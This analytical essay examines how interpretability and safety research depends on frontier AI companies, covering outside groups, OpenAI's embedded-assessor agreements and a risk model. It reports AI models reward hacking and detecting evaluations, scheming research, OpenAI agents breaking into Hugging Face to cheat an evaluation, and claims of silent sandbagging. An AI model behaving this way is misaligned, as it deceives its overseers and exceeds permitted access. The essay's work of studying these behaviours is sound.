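Goodfire, which Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded in 2024, has ties to all three companies. McGrath had started Google DeepMind's interpretability team, and Nick Cammarata joined from OpenAI. Anthropic took part in Goodfire's $50 million investment round in April 2025, led by Menlo Ventures, a large investor in Anthropic. If Anthropic lost interest, Goodfire could probably find other money, since OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for the company. Goodfire's product, Silico, also comes in versions for the life sciences and robotics, so it could attract customers beyond frontier laboratories.

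Goodfire can do much of its research without the three companies' models. Its paper *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward through a shortcut without doing the task as intended. The researchers tested three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts. They then wrote simple artificial examples of code and subtracted one average activation from another to get a direction, much as Anthropic's team had done for test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

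To check what the direction meant, they searched internet text for the passages that activated it most strongly. One passage described manufacturers who design processors to run fast only during speed tests. Probes for this signal caught cases that a second model missed when reading the first model's written reasoning.

All three of these models come from Chinese developers, as does the Qwen model behind Cammarata's claims about readable neurons. Goodfire's research might suffer more if those developers stopped publishing weights than if Anthropic sold its Goodfire shares.

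Transluce, a nonprofit, relies less on frontier companies for its people. Two academics, Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded it in 2024. The work by Arora, Wu and colleagues on tracing circuits through neurons came from Transluce and used an open model. Transluce also builds free tools, including Docent, which helps people search long records of what an AI agent did.

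Apollo Research relies far more on company models. In its first year it had an interpretability team, which had published three papers by May 2024, according to Apollo Research (2024). Two of its researchers, Lee Sharkey and Lucius Bushnaq, had moved to Goodfire by mid-2025. Apollo is now better known for testing whether models scheme (secretly work against their developers). An outside group can therefore also lose interpretability researchers to employers other than the frontier companies.

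Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a 9 July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which Apollo compared the model with earlier checkpoints (versions saved partway through training). Only OpenAI could supply these checkpoints. Without them, Apollo could still test the released model and study scheming in open models, but it could not trace when a behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.6.

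University groups have their own staff and some public money. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation awarded $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, which David Bau's laboratory at Northeastern University runs. The Fabric loads large open models onto shared computers, so that students elsewhere can read or change the models' activations without buying the hardware. But universities lose people to the companies. Sam Marks worked on *Sparse Feature Circuits* with Bau and later joined Anthropic, and Josh Engels left his PhD for Google DeepMind.

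Governments also employ interpretability researchers. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had a white-box team led by Joseph Bloom, who wrote SAELens, a widely used library for training sparse autoencoders. The government funds the institute, so no company can close the team. But the team still needs agreements with developers to examine unreleased models. If developers withdrew, it would be limited to open models, much like a university group.

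### Which tools would outlast their sponsors

After leaving Anthropic, Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens, a library for reading and changing the activations of open language models. He based much of its design on Garcon, a private tool that Nelson Elhage had built at Anthropic, so outside researchers benefited from software they could not use themselves. Other people now maintain TransformerLens, and its code is open, so it doesn't depend on Nanda's present employer.

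| Tool | Origin | What would stop if the sponsor withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Nanda, after he left Anthropic | Little, since no frontier company sponsors it |
| Neuronpedia | Decode Research, an outside group | The public website, until someone else hosted the code |
| Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind | New autoencoders for later Gemma models |
| Circuit-tracing software | Anthropic's Fellows program, with Decode Research | Anthropic's contributions to new versions |
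| Olmo | Ai2, a nonprofit laboratory | New models and training data |

Neuronpedia needs steady funding to keep its servers running. It would also become less useful if the companies stopped giving it material to display. It hosts Gemma Scope 2, Anthropic's circuit-tracing tool and the sparse models from leogao's post. Researchers could download these and work on them elsewhere, but that would be less convenient than following a link to a feature and checking a colleague's claim about it in seconds, as people once did with OpenAI's Microscope.

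Gemma Scope is harder to replace. Each autoencoder fits one layer of one model, so an autoencoder for Gemma 3 can't be used directly on its successor. Few universities could match Google DeepMind's computing power, so outsiders would have to train far fewer autoencoders, perhaps for only one or two layers.

The circuit-tracing software has the same weakness, since it needs a transcoder (the readable substitute for a model's neurons) for every new model. Recent work on neurons could make both tools less necessary. If researchers can read a model's own neurons, they don't have to train a second network first, so losing a sponsor who pays for that training matters less.

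### What Olmo makes possible

Gemma, Qwen and Kimi are open only in that anyone may download their weights. For its Olmo models, Ai2 also publishes the training data, intermediate checkpoints, reproducible training recipes and evaluation software. In 2026 Goodfire used all of these to find out why a round of training had made Olmo 3 less safe.

The round was preference training, in which developers show a model many prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, to make it more likely to write responses like the preferred ones. The examples don't specify what they are meant to teach, so the model may learn something its developers didn't intend. For example, the preferred response to a dangerous question might be detailed and well written, and the rejected one a curt refusal. A developer may want to teach good writing, but the example also teaches the model to answer dangerous questions.

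Goodfire found that preference training improved Olmo's general abilities but also made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, for example when the user presented them as part of a story. The researchers traced part of this greater willingness to examples in Dolci, Ai2's preference dataset, in which the preferred response encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it. They then tested targeted changes meant to reduce harmful compliance while keeping the general improvement.

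A hypothetical version of such a test shows why finished weights are not enough. Suppose Olmo complies with 10 of 100 harmful requests before preference training and 25 afterwards. Researchers go back to the earlier checkpoint, remove 500 suspect examples, repeat the training, and find that the model now complies with 16. Any removal might have some effect, so they also repeat the training without 500 examples chosen at random, and get 24:

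effect of the suspect examples = (25 − 16) − (25 − 24) = 8

The suspect examples account for about 8 of the 15 additional harmful answers. To measure this, the researchers need the individual examples, the checkpoint from just before preference training, and the recipe for repeating the training exactly. Leon Bergen, who works at Goodfire and teaches at the University of California, San Diego, told Ai2 that the team didn't have to guess which part of the process had caused an effect, because it could change one part and compare the result with the official checkpoints.

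Goodfire's method, which it calls predictive data debugging, also predicts changes before a full training run, and it found one that developers would be unlikely to test for. Dolci contained a cluster of requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish, and preference training made Olmo more willing to write such stories. Developers could use the same method to find dangerous changes they had not anticipated.

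This is close to the work on generalisation that Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic now wants to do, and outsiders could continue it if Anthropic stopped. They would then depend on Ai2, which has its own sponsors, though it is not a frontier company. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set it up, and in 2025 the National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia pledged it $152 million. If that support ended, the published versions of Olmo would still be as useful for studying basic questions about training, but they would become steadily less like the models that companies sell.

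### What still needs a frontier company

The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights, and its developers have far less computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic. A method that works on Olmo may fail on a much larger model, and some behaviour may appear only in the most capable models. Outsiders can reduce this problem by studying the best open-weight models. Goodfire found that Kimi, GLM and Qwen models detected that they were being evaluated and reasoned about hidden tests. Until recently, researchers had mostly studied this behaviour inside the companies.

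Other questions can be answered only by studying the specific model involved. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire could look for a reward-hacking signal in Qwen, but outside researchers would need access from OpenAI to look for it in the agents that carried out the attack.

Apollo Research argued in September that outside evaluators need the same access as employees, including during training and not only shortly before release. It warned that a model might do serious damage while a company is using it internally, well before release. Much of the risk, it said, also comes from the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and nobody can judge those from the weights. A finished model may also recognise a safety test, so evaluators need to look inside it or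 at earlier versions.

### OpenAI's terms for embedded assessors

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman went further and promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, the company published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including one that gives it time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The November agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce followed.

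| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, and some staff |
| Goodfire | Model internals, mainly during training | Internals of OpenAI's models, through Goodfire's own platform |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
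| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, their raw written reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts |

Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's description of these arrangements. METR may set its own priorities within the chosen training run, so it has more freedom than a contractor with a list of tasks. Goodfire is the only one of the four that works mainly on interpretability.

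#### Duration and control

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public account of the conditions for outside access. Transluce's staff have six weeks on site at OpenAI from early December 2026, with access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends, after checking for security problems and conflicts of interest.

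Transluce takes no payment for the work, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and desks. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not finalised the details. Transluce's list of what it may see includes written reasoning and records but doesn't mention weights or activations, so the nonprofit may do no interpretability research during its six weeks at OpenAI, although it has done well-known work in the field.

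Apollo's team is larger and will stay longer. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking at training, evaluations and internal use.

#### Redaction and publication

Transluce controls its report's conclusions, but OpenAI will see the report first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other nonpublic information. Transluce may tell readers if the removals seriously affected its conclusions, and it will say what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the full version.

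Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. This restriction matters more to the wider field than the redactions. If assessors discovered a new kind of deception in an unreleased model, OpenAI could correct it, but researchers elsewhere would not learn what to look for in their own models.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a point, Apollo can say so, and readers would then know that something was missing but not what it was.

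METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for assessing its open gpt-oss models and submitted the text to OpenAI before publication. OpenAI had METR remove one reference to an earlier draft of a paper, which the company considered confidential, and METR's conclusions did not change. This precedent is mildly reassuring, but OpenAI was about to give those models away. It has much more to protect when assessors study an unreleased model in training.

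#### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Many safety researchers thought the arrangements fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, who help outsiders notice what they have missed. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance. Von Arx also objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, in which staff discuss their work.

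Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, called the September promise an overpromise that the company wanted to "quietly walk back". Korbak has a dispute with OpenAI, but he also had direct experience as its technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. Transluce, which has no such dispute, writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

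OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said that assessors may ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who runs its outside assurance programme, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible groups without being forced to, but agreed that it had not met Altman's commitment.

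Apollo complained in early December, when its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and accused Apollo of trying to influence a decision while talks continued (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Nightingale judged that the access on offer was not enough for Apollo to assess the claims it had agreed to assess. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the original terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

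Chen's word "initial" could explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI had planned Apollo's work in two stages and may have been describing only the first. But it had promised Apollo selected public and unreleased models for that stage, along with monitoring records. If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo was getting less than OpenAI had announced for the first stage three weeks earlier.

The dispute also shows how quickly this kind of access can shrink. OpenAI left six evaluators with too little to study without cancelling the pilot or dismissing anyone. Apollo's right to describe its limits in public is some protection, since outsiders heard of the problem within weeks, whereas they had waited ten months to learn that OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of computing power.

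### Limits on ordinary use

Far more outside researchers use the companies' models as paying customers than as embedded assessors. These customers have the models write code, run experiments and describe what makes a neuron fire. In June 2026 Anthropic faced a complaint that its models might silently limit their help with machine-learning research. Whether or not the complaint was justified, silent limits would do more harm than open ones, because a researcher who gets deliberately weak code may conclude that a good idea has failed instead of turning to another company's model.

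One bad answer proves nothing, because every model makes mistakes. Researchers could instead give a model 100 programming tasks from interpretability and 100 of similar difficulty from another field, such as weather forecasting. Suppose it solves 70 of the first set and 90 of the second, while a rival company's model solves 85 and 88. The rival's results suggest that the interpretability tasks are slightly harder, and they allow a correction:

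unexplained shortfall = (90 − 70) − (88 − 85) = 17

A shortfall of 17 tasks in 100 would justify asking the company for an explanation, but it would not prove that the company had imposed a limit, since one model may have learned more about interpretability than the other. Outside researchers would still need the company to state which kinds of research it restricts and whether its models' responses indicate when a restriction applies.

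## Other company laboratories and a model of the risk

AI research as a whole depends on companies much more for models than for researchers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to companies and one to universities. In 2024, universities produced 68.1% of AI publications and companies 11.5%. Interpretability is more concentrated in companies, since the three frontier laboratories may employ between a quarter and a half of the field's full-time researchers.

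Companies' share of AI papers has changed little during the boom. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, counted 12,520 AI preprints (papers posted before formal publication) in 2021 and 44,832 in 2025. Of those whose authors' employers they could identify, 38% had at least one company author in 2021 and 35% did in 2025. They left more than a third of the 2025 papers unclassified, but a hand check of 50 of these suggests that including them would make little difference.

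Maganur and Kejriwal also compared the number of joint papers by company and university researchers with the number expected if authors teamed up at random. Suppose that 80% of authors work at universities and 20% at companies. The chance that a random team of three includes both kinds is:

1 − 0.8³ − 0.2³ = 0.48

If only 24% of such papers are joint, the index is 0.24/0.48, or 0.5. The actual index was well below 1 in every major subfield. Where the index is that low, few outsiders have worked closely enough with a company team to take over its projects. Interpretability may do better than AI as a whole, because MATS and Anthropic's Fellows program bring outsiders into company projects.

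Companies have more influence than you would expect from the number of papers they publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for work on AI safety and reliability than any of the major US universities in the study. Stanford HAI's count of company papers among the year's 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, but it must exclude papers that companies wrote with universities, because Google alone had a part in seven of the 2024 papers.

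### Microsoft Research Silicon Valley, 2014

On 18 September 2014, researchers at Microsoft's Silicon Valley laboratory learned that it would close the next day, according to CRA's *The Closing of MSR Silicon Valley* (2014). The laboratory was one of Microsoft's 12 research laboratories and worked mainly on distributed computing, in which many machines share a task. Computational Complexity's *Goodbye MSR-SVC* (2014) counted 50 researchers, 15 of them in theory. Bailis's *MSR Silicon Valley Systems Projects I Have Loved* (2014) counted 75, including Leslie Lamport, who had just won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

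Nobody claimed that the research had failed. Microsoft's new chief executive, Satya Nadella, was cutting 18,000 jobs, and Shum wrote in *Microsoft Open Letter to Academic Research Community* that every part of the company had to share in the cuts. More than 1,000 people still worked at Microsoft's other research laboratories. Lipton (2014), a theorist, blamed pressure on the company's cash flow as customers moved from PCs to mobile devices. He also repeated a friend's view that no senior manager had been able to defend investments that would take more than ten years to mature.

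Twenty-eight researchers signed an open letter of protest. IEEE Spectrum's *Scientific Community Blasts Microsoft for Closing of Silicon Valley Lab* reports that many of the staff would have no prospect of a job until September 2015, because universities had already started their year. The signatories asked Microsoft to pay for temporary posts at universities. Welsh (2014), who knew many of the signatories, thought they were wrong about the staff's career prospects. Microsoft offered some of the staff jobs at its other laboratories and said it would not necessarily end their projects, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Responds To Academic Research Community With An Open Letter*.

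The field could lose a lot even if the researchers had good career prospects, because fifteen theorists can all find work and never write another paper together. The field also lost a place to train. A commenter on Windows on Theory's *Farewell Microsoft-Research Silicon Valley Lab* (2014) expected the researchers to do well, but remarked that almost every computer scientist of the commenter's generation had spent time at Microsoft Research as an intern, postdoc or visitor. Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly trains researchers through MATS.

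Microsoft also removed the laboratory from its website within days, and the blog Computational Complexity had saved a copy of the page only the night before. Anthropic publishes its main interpretability papers on its own site, so outsiders would be wise to keep copies.

The Silicon Valley laboratory resembles the interpretability teams in its small size, its long-term work and the short notice its staff received, but its researchers needed different things to continue their work. A theorist can finish a proof at any university, while someone who built systems such as Dryad, the laboratory's software for spreading a computation over many machines, also needed the machines. An interpretability researcher who studies Claude needs Claude, which no university can supply.

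### Meta's cuts of October 2025

Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025 while still hiring for the same division. According to Virginia Business' *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025), the cuts affected Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), Meta's long-standing basic research unit, and the teams for AI products and infrastructure. Meta encouraged the affected staff to apply for its other jobs. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) adds that the cuts did not affect TBD Lab, a new group with many highly paid recent recruits.

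Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, explained the cuts in a memo, writing that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision and that each person would be "more load-bearing". Lack of money was not the stated reason, and Fortune (2025) puts Meta's planned AI investment for that year at $72 billion. A company can therefore shrink its basic research while spending more on AI than ever.

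An interpretability team of eight people already makes decisions quickly, so Wang's reason would apply poorly to it. The change in priorities is a closer parallel, since a newer group with more urgent work kept its staff while FAIR lost some. Researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept their jobs but changed subject, which should do less harm. The figure of 600 includes product and infrastructure staff, so it is a poor measure of how much basic research Meta lost.

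### What scientists lose in a takeover or an accident

Studies of company takeovers have larger samples. Verginer, Parisi and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity*, followed 15,318 inventors through 1,375 acquisitions between 1990 and 2010. They compared the change in each inventor's output after an acquisition with the change over the same period for inventors whose companies were not bought.

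Acquisitions reduced inventor retention by 13.5% and inventors' citation-weighted patent output by 35%. Output fell more among inventors who stayed with the new owner than among those who left. This suggests that a team can lose much of its output without losing its members. If OpenAI's talks about buying Goodfire had led to a deal, keeping the staff would not have guaranteed that they kept producing. But a drug patent is a commercial product, and a buyer may stop a project because it duplicates one of its own, so the 35% drop may not apply to published research on neural networks.

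Leaving a company laboratory can also be compared to losing equipment in an accident. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) distinguish general equipment, which a scientist can buy again, from specialised equipment built up over years. They argue that specialised equipment strongly affects how much scientists produce and which questions they pursue. For someone leaving Anthropic, rented chips would be general equipment, while the transcoders and software built for Claude would be specialised. Olah's group had to rebuild such software after leaving OpenAI. Unlike equipment destroyed in an accident, though, a model still exists after the researcher leaves, and the company can restore access whenever it chooses.

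### Why a company keeps a team or cuts it

Debugging is a company's most immediate reason to keep an interpretability team. When a model attacks a real system, its developer has to find the cause and, Lindsey adds, explain it to the public in terms people can follow.

Evidence of safety is a related reason. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 the company announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic will eventually have to decide whether to resume, and evidence from models' activations could help because models can recognise a test and behave well during it. This motive would be stronger if regulators began to demand such evidence. OpenAI has already presented Goodfire's assignment as part of its commitments under a White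 House accord.

A respected team also attracts recruits and improves a company's reputation. Microsoft's reputation suffered in 2014, when professors wrote in the protest letter that they could no longer recommend the company as highly to their students. However, the warning came after the closure, so it could only have influenced other companies or Microsoft's next decision.

Cost is a weak reason for cutting a team, at least at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. But it is short of computing power. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. He also reads the filing as a plan to have AI speed up the development of better AI, without which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals. An interpretability project that might explain a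 neural network in ten years has to compete with that plan for chips.

Urgent safety problems make a team more valuable but can pull it away from long-term research, as happened at Anthropic. Anthropic's pause shows how strong the demand for immediate safety work had become, though it came only three days before Lindsey's announcement and cannot have caused a shift that had taken a year.

Anthropic's ownership offers some protection against investors who want quick returns. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance stockholders' interests with its purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake would elect a majority of the board. On other matters put to stockholders, the co-founders, including Olah, would jointly hold 50.1% of the votes. None of these rules requires the company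 to do interpretability research, and its team changed direction while the founders were in charge.

### Concentrating the work or spreading it

People who want to study the most capable models have good reason to work at the companies that make them. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and three of the most important developers no longer disclose how much data they train on. Company researchers can examine a model during training and tell the engineers what they find the same day. They can also share expensive tools such as transcoders, which need to be trained only once for the whole team. If dangerous AI is only a few years away, an imperfect monitor installed in time may prevent more harm than a much better theory published later.

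Spreading interpretability research across more organizations keeps a few companies' business incentives from deciding which questions get studied. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* concludes that these incentives increasingly shape what leading AI companies study. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that company-funded research is more insular than research without such funding, and cites more recent work and fewer older papers. A field that worked only this way could easily leave an old mistake uncorrected. Universities are not the only places where researchers return to old claims, however. Cammarata's re-examination of the 2020 evidence for superposition came from a start-up.

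Outsiders with access to a company's model can also publish an unwelcome finding about it without risking their jobs. And if one employer loses interest in a line of research, others may still fund it.

### A model of the yearly loss

A simple model can estimate how much of the field's work would disappear in an average year because a company changed its mind:

expected loss = Σ sᵢ · pᵢ · uᵢ

For each company i, sᵢ is its share of the field's work, pᵢ is the chance of an abrupt change in a given year, and uᵢ is the fraction of the affected work that nobody continues elsewhere. Suppose that one company has 30% of the field and two others have 10% each. Each has a 20% chance of changing, and 40% of the work is not continued:

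(0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4) + (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4) + (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.024 + 0.008 + 0.008 = 4%

The average conceals large differences between years, which depend on whether the companies change at the same time.

| Work lost in the year | Chance if companies act independently | Chance if they always change together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% | 80% |
| 4% | 25.6% | 0% |
| 8% | 3.2% | 0% |
| 12% | 12.8% | 0% |
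| 16% | 6.4% | 0% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 20% |

Both columns average 4%. But if the companies act independently, all three change in the same year only 0.8% of the time (0.2³), or once in 125 years. If they always change together, the field loses 20% of its work one year in five.

The truth is probably somewhere between. Complete independence is hard to believe, because Google DeepMind and Anthropic moved in the same direction a year apart, partly in response to the same kinds of model behaviour. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a shared shock, such as a chip shortage or a wave of incidents, that changes all three companies. To keep each company's total chance of changing at 20%, its chance in a year without a shock must be about 11%. All three then change together in 10.1% of years, and only 0.1 percentage points of that is due to coincidence. Estimating the chance of a very bad year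 therefore requires studying what the companies have in common.

#### Which input matters most

The model multiplies its three inputs, so doubling any one of them for every company doubles the expected loss. The most important input is therefore the one with the widest range of plausible values.

| Input | Range | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' combined share | 25% to 60% | 2% to 4.8% |
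| Chance of change per year | 5% to 25% | 1% to 5% |
| Fraction not continued | 10% to 80% | 1% to 8% |

The range for the share comes from the counts of researchers. The chance of change is a rough estimate from the case histories. OpenAI's team lost its leader in 2021, OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in 2024, and the other two companies announced new directions in 2025 and 2026. The three companies have run interpretability teams for roughly 20 years in total, so four changes come to 20% a year for each company. Adding Dan Mossing's apparent departure raises this to 25%, and counting only the dissolution lowers it to 5%.

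The fraction of work not continued has the widest range because nobody has measured it. It also determines how much the field loses in a year when all three companies change at once, from 5% of its work if outsiders continue nearly everything to 40% if they continue very little.

This fraction depends heavily on the models involved. Suppose that two thirds of a company's interpretability work uses open models, and outsiders drop only 20% of it. The other third uses the company's own models, and outsiders have to drop 80%:

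(2/3 × 20%) + (1/3 × 80%) = 40%

If an access agreement let outsiders continue half of the work on the company's own models, the total would fall to 30% and the expected loss from 4% to 3%. If the company instead moved all its research to its own models and allowed no outside access, the total would rise to 80% and the expected loss to 8%, even if its team did not grow.

The model overstates the loss from a change of direction, since a redirected team keeps doing useful work. If half of a team's research continues as before, the formula should use only half of that team's share. The model can also understate the loss because it leaves out imitation. If a company with 30% of the field abandons a topic and a tenth of everyone else does the same, the affected share rises to 37%.

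The model also leaves out the benefit of concentration in ordinary years. If working inside a company makes researchers 10% more productive, and half the field works there, the field produces about 5% more in an ordinary year. That slightly exceeds the average loss of 4%, so concentration would be worth the risk on average. If 80% of the work were not continued, the average loss would be 8%, which is more than the gain.
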